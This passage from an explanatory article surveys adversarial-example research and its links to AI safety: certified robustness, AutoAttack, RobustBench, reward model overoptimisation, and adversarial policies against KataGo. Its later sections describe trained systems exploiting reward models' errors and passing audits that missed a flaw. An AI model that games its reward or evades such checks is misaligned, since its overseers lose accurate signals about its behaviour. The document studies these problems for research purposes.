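h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network answers A if s is positive and B otherwise. Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1.

| Quantity | Value without an attack | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
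| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| s | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The lowest possible score in the table is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This is above zero, so no permitted perturbation can change the answer from A.

The range for s is wider than necessary because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that cannot occur together. The value of h₁ reaches 0.8 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ reaches 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7. The true minimum of s is 0.6. At ε = 0.3, the method gives a lower limit of −0.4, so it cannot certify the network, although the true minimum is 0.2 and the network is still safe. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

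Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight ranges. Computing the ranges takes about as long as classifying two images, so they could do it at every training step. Their final objective gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on the worst scores that the ranges allow. The 2014 objective has the same form, but its second term is the loss on the FGSM image. That term can underestimate the worst-case loss, whereas the loss computed from the ranges is always at least as large as the worst case.

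Guaranteeing robustness lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues proved that 32.0% of test images were both correctly classified and safe, up from 21.8% in earlier research. Eight years later, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 35.8% with a network of the same general type, which classified only 53.7% of clean images correctly. At the smaller limit of 2/255, their certified accuracy was 65.1% and their clean accuracy was 79.2%.

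They trained this network to imitate another with the same architecture that had undergone ordinary adversarial training. The adversarially trained network did better in tests at 8/255, with 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% accuracy under strong attacks. But the verification software could not certify any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each, even though many of them may well be safe.

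The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, which has 54.8% clean accuracy. SortNet belongs to a family of networks designed to limit how fast their class scores can change as the input changes, a limit known as the Lipschitz constant. If this limit is known, the gap between the two highest scores shows how far an image can move before the answer could change. The network computes that gap whenever it classifies an image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The approach owes more to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper than to FGSM. Brau and colleagues note that the 2013 paper had already calculated such limits for ordinary networks and found them very large.

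### Classifying many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for networks too large for bound propagation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that is now standard. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the next. The answer then cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

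R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that would produce the same vote at the original image. The one whose vote changes fastest as the image moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. With two classes, its probability of answering A after a perturbation of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works with networks of any size.

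The guarantee differs from that of bound propagation in two respects. First, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network and Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. Reducing that chance takes more samples. Second, R is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than a max norm. A length of 1 allows an attacker to change one value by the full 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one level gives a length of about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example.

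On ImageNet, the network that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 2, certified accuracy was 19% and standard accuracy 57%. Adding more noise to the images extends the radius but also hides the object. Newer methods have improved on these numbers. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75. Methods that use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, lead the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but they take 9 to 12 times as long as the method that paper proposes. Certified distances are still typically smaller than perturbations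 that people cannot see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

These certificates show only that a network's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

### AutoAttack

Most defences have no certificate, so their measured robustness depends on the attacks used to test them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needed no tuning for each defence. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant, which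 makes the network look robust without changing any of its answers.

AutoAttack, a robustness test, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that take smaller steps when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

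Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The variety of attacks mattered, since one CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss but 0.0% under PGD with the loss introduced with AutoAttack.

Another example is k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch units on and off, which makes the gradient less useful for finding attacks. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack left accuracy at 32.3% or higher, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four AutoAttack attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.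 More restarts of Square Attack later helped reduce it to 7.4%. Croce and Hein accordingly describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which is compatible with the view that a full evaluation needs an attack designed by hand.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard, launched in 2020, that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard uses that lower figure. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 as of April 2026.

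| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Network with a proof of robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| One-step training with a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network with extra training images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Training with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
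| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading entry, from 2024, uses a refined form of adversarial training with ten gradient sign steps for each training image. Most of the improvement since Mądry and colleagues has come from larger networks and more training images. One-step training scores less than a point below the original PGD result, but nearly all the later gains came from methods that use several steps.

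A defence's measured robustness can fall when it is tested with a different attack. MeanSparse modifies the leading network after training by adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scored 75.28%, which would have put it 1.57 points ahead of the original. But the operation also interferes with the gradient, and PGD combined with BPDA reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original's. Another defence on the leaderboard fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

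Better attacks cannot lower the certified network's robust accuracy below 32.24%, the share of test images that its developers proved are correctly classified and safe. Existing attacks show that the share is at most 32.64%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 points, or 40 images out of 10,000. The leader's 73.71% is only an upper limit, and a better attack could lower it by any amount. The certified network's robustness is known more precisely, but its clean accuracy is about half the leader's.

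### A ceiling near 90%

The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know why such a simple dataset remained unsolved. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to formulas such as

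L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, whereas E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Poorer synthetic images raise that floor.

The researchers used the formulas to choose efficient combinations of network and dataset size. One of the resulting networks beat the previous record by about a percentage point with the same amount of training computation and less than a third as many weights. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This forecast covers one family of networks and one training method, and it extrapolates far beyond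 the experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations in total.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. If people classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 images (7.3% of the test set) invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original class. This share is somewhat below the paper's headline figure of about 10%, which is the human error rate. In 39% of the invalid images, the perturbation had produced what looked like an object of another class and misled most of the human labellers in the same way as the network.

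The study was small and its labellers knew the project, but it challenges an assumption behind both the benchmark and the 2014 paper, that a perturbation with a small enough max norm leaves the correct label unchanged. On tiny photographs, a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes does change the correct label. The problem grows as defences improve, because an attack often has to alter what the image appears to show to fool a robust network, whereas alterations that mean nothing to people can fool an undefended one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations made against robust networks were also better at fooling people.

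The gap between networks and people remains about 17 points when invalid images are removed. The leader's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, but estimated human accuracy also rises, from 90.5% to 96.5%. The max-norm test can therefore still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but a score of 100% would no longer be desirable, because a network would have to keep labelling an image a horse after the attack had turned it into a picture of something else. Certificates at the same ε have the same flaw, since a network earns them by keeping its answer across the entire permitted range.

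Carlini and colleagues had already called limits of this kind "highly limited" as models of real threats. They defended such limits as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That argument does not apply to the invalid images, where a changed answer may be the right one.

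## Adversarial examples in AI safety and alignment research

AI safety researchers care about adversarial examples partly because developers often train one AI system using scores from another. If the scoring model makes confident mistakes on unusual inputs, as image classifiers do, training can push the first system towards producing those inputs, even without a human attacker.

### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took from the paper

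Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase (a side effect), hide a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking), need more human checking than people have time for, try something dangerous while learning, or meet conditions unlike those in its training. Adversarial examples are not one of the five, and Google's announcement of the paper, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), does not mention them.

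"Concrete Problems" cites the 2014 paper twice, both times under reward hacking. The first citation is in a passage on "abstract rewards". Nobody can write a formula for "the office is clean", so a neural network may have to learn the concept, and neural networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". Amodei and colleagues also cite Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper for this point. They add that a learned reward with many inputs may be open to hacking if it is far too high in even one direction. The 2014 paper's arithmetic gives a reason to expect such directions, since small contributions from many inputs can add up to a large score.

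The second citation appears in a list of ten possible remedies, where the 2014 paper is the only source cited for adversarial training. But Amodei and colleagues note that adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Adversarial training would not help in that case, because the robot's vision network has made no error.

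The section of "Concrete Problems" on unfamiliar conditions deals with ordinary changes, such as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings has to handle noise, and does not discuss adversarial examples. The direct contribution of the fast gradient sign method paper to "Concrete Problems" was therefore limited to a reason to distrust learned rewards and one partial remedy.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

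Many developers train language models with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This training changes answers to raise a fixed reward model's score, just as FGSM changes an image to raise a fixed classifier's loss.

An answer's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the answer's favour. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, does this without the reward model's gradient, by generating answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers limit how far the language model moves from its starting behaviour, rather than using an ε to keep each answer close to some original. They measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler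 (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of the model's answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for them.

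They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

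Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This resembles the 2014 paper's claim that classifiers fail on inputs unlikely to occur naturally. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

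Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation, and a larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one. But the experiments do not cover a language model that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. They describe adversarial robustness as a very closely related field, citing the 2013 paper but not the 2014 one.

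More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to its starting behaviour cannot be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this setting, provide no information about the others. If every answer is relevant, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the second limit by only about 8%.

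Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the proof's assumptions are too strict. The predicted pattern still explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, developers risk optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

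Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) also put the remedy suggested in 2016 into practice. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model scores highly, and added those answers to the reward model's training data. The new reward models allowed longer and more stable training before reward hacking set in. The training loop is the one from 2014, but the attack searches over whole answers instead of using the gradient sign step.

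### Robustness as a named safety problem

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) of DeepMind turned eight safety problems, including "robustness to adversaries", into small games on a grid. Their opening list cites only the 2013 paper for adversarial examples, but the later discussion also cites the 2014 paper. In the robustness game, an agent chooses between two boxes after an opponent has predicted its choice and put the reward in the box the agent is less likely to pick, so the agent does best by choosing at random. The game involves no perturbations. One of the two learning algorithms tested found a nearly optimal strategy. The other relied on the random moves built into its training and did badly once these became rare.

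Leike and colleagues also argued that robustness should have lower priority than specification, the problem of giving an agent the right reward. An agent usually gets more reward by becoming more robust, so training tends to improve robustness, but the agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument is persuasive for an agent's own perception, but not for a learned reward model, because the agent gains from the reward model's errors. The reward model's poor robustness then causes a specification problem for the agent.

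*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a major research agenda, lists robustness first among four problems, followed by monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the list as a revision and expansion of "Concrete Problems", and Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both papers. In the section on alignment, they call for adversarially robust reward functions and regular tests for loopholes. This is essentially the 2016 argument, but they do not cite the 2014 paper. For attacks on machine learning in general, they cite Biggio and colleagues and the 2013 paper. They also cite Mądry and colleagues, whose training method descends from the one in the 2014 paper.

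The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, an official assessment written by experts from many countries, lists adversarial training among the methods for making models more reliable. It also warns that attackers can still get around the resulting safeguards with low to moderate effort.

### The argument that alignment methods need robustness

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, made the fullest case for connecting the two fields in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The argument has four steps:

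1. A moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that performs a non-trivial task.
2. Greater capability will not necessarily remove this weakness.
3. Most alignment proposals use "helper" models to train or check the main system.
4. Training often rewards the main system for exploiting its helper's errors.

If all four are true, many alignment proposals will fail unless helpers become robust or the methods can tolerate helpers that are not. The risk depends on how developers use the helper, and the essay gives these subjective ratings:

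| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges of difficult tasks | Medium | High | High |
| Model that learns to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of an imitating model that solve problems together and train a successor | High | Low | Medium |
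| Tool that audits a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditing tool is safer because its verdicts aren't used directly to train the main system. But if developers change the training and retry after each failed audit, they may eventually produce a system that passes because the tool missed a flaw. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to gradient masking in adversarially trained networks.

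Developers can also correct a reward model's errors during training by updating it with new human judgements. This works only if people notice the errors in time and are not fooled themselves. According to the essay, even regularly updated reward models have given high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers limit the KL divergence.

The essay gives personal estimates of a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay cites cryptography as a hopeful precedent, because codebreakers kept defeating ciphers for decades until designers found ones that have lasted. It favours research on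 alignment methods that can tolerate vulnerable models, since that area had received much less attention than robustness itself.

### Superhuman Go programs

The second step of the argument relies largely on experiments with the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo should have been hard to exploit, because it played far better than any human and had learned by playing against itself, so it had already trained against an opponent trying to exploit its weaknesses.

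The attacking program could only make legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position. It used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's moves when planning ahead. The researchers trained it only on games against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker. The new attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo forms a large ring of stones and does not respond when the attacker is about to capture it.

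| KataGo's search per move | Second attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% |
| 4,096 positions, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions, without the passing rule | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Training the second attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs.

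A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested three defences: training on positions built by hand to show the weakness, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. In one case, the researchers adapted an existing attacker using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and it won with a slight variation of its old strategy.

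These results are strong evidence that superhuman performance does not guarantee robustness. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because the attackers trained for a long time against a fixed opponent, whereas developers can update a reward model. The attacks also use little of the 2014 paper's method. They have no ε and do not use the gradient of KataGo's loss with respect to its input, and Wang and colleagues credit the 2013 paper as their inspiration.

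### Larger models and longer reasoning

Attacks of this family also work on language models, so researchers have tested whether size or reasoning time protects them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) compared models spanning three orders of magnitude in size and found that size alone did not consistently make them more robust. Adversarial training helped, but when the defender doubled the computation used for it, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it may not last.

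Giving models more time to reason has produced more encouraging results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, with no adversarial training for the tasks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, including cases where the rules were ambiguous, which more reasoning cannot resolve. Extra search similarly helped KataGo, but the weakness remained at every level of search tested.

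### Doubts from within the field

Some researchers who helped develop the study of adversarial examples have also criticised it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. A real attacker seldom has to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. Someone trying to get past a filter can rotate an image, crop it or choose a different one.

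Hendrycks and colleagues drew on this criticism in urging researchers to study visible and unexpected attacks. They noted that malware only has to evade the detector and need not resemble a harmless program. The same applies to attacks on reward models. A language model in training can produce any answer, so proving that small changes to an answer do not affect its score would leave most of the problem unsolved.

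In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had given attackers too much freedom and defenders too little, which had held back practical defences. A company can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and change its model, but many academic tests allow none of this. If this criticism is right, the long record of broken defences makes deployed systems look more vulnerable than they are. It is less reassuring about reward models, because the model being trained against one gets a very large number of scored attempts.

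In a 2024 talk, Carlini argued that alignment researchers should learn from the adversarial-example field, which had produced thousands of papers in a decade without solving its simplest problem, robustness to small changes in images. That problem at least had a precise definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, developed the point in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. A computer can check whether an image perturbation stays within ε and whether the label has changed, but researchers studying language models must first decide what counts as a harmful answer, and they often rely on another model to judge it, which may make mistakes. Gao and colleagues avoided this difficulty only by treating their gold model as correct by definition, so their curves leave out any gap between that model and what people want.
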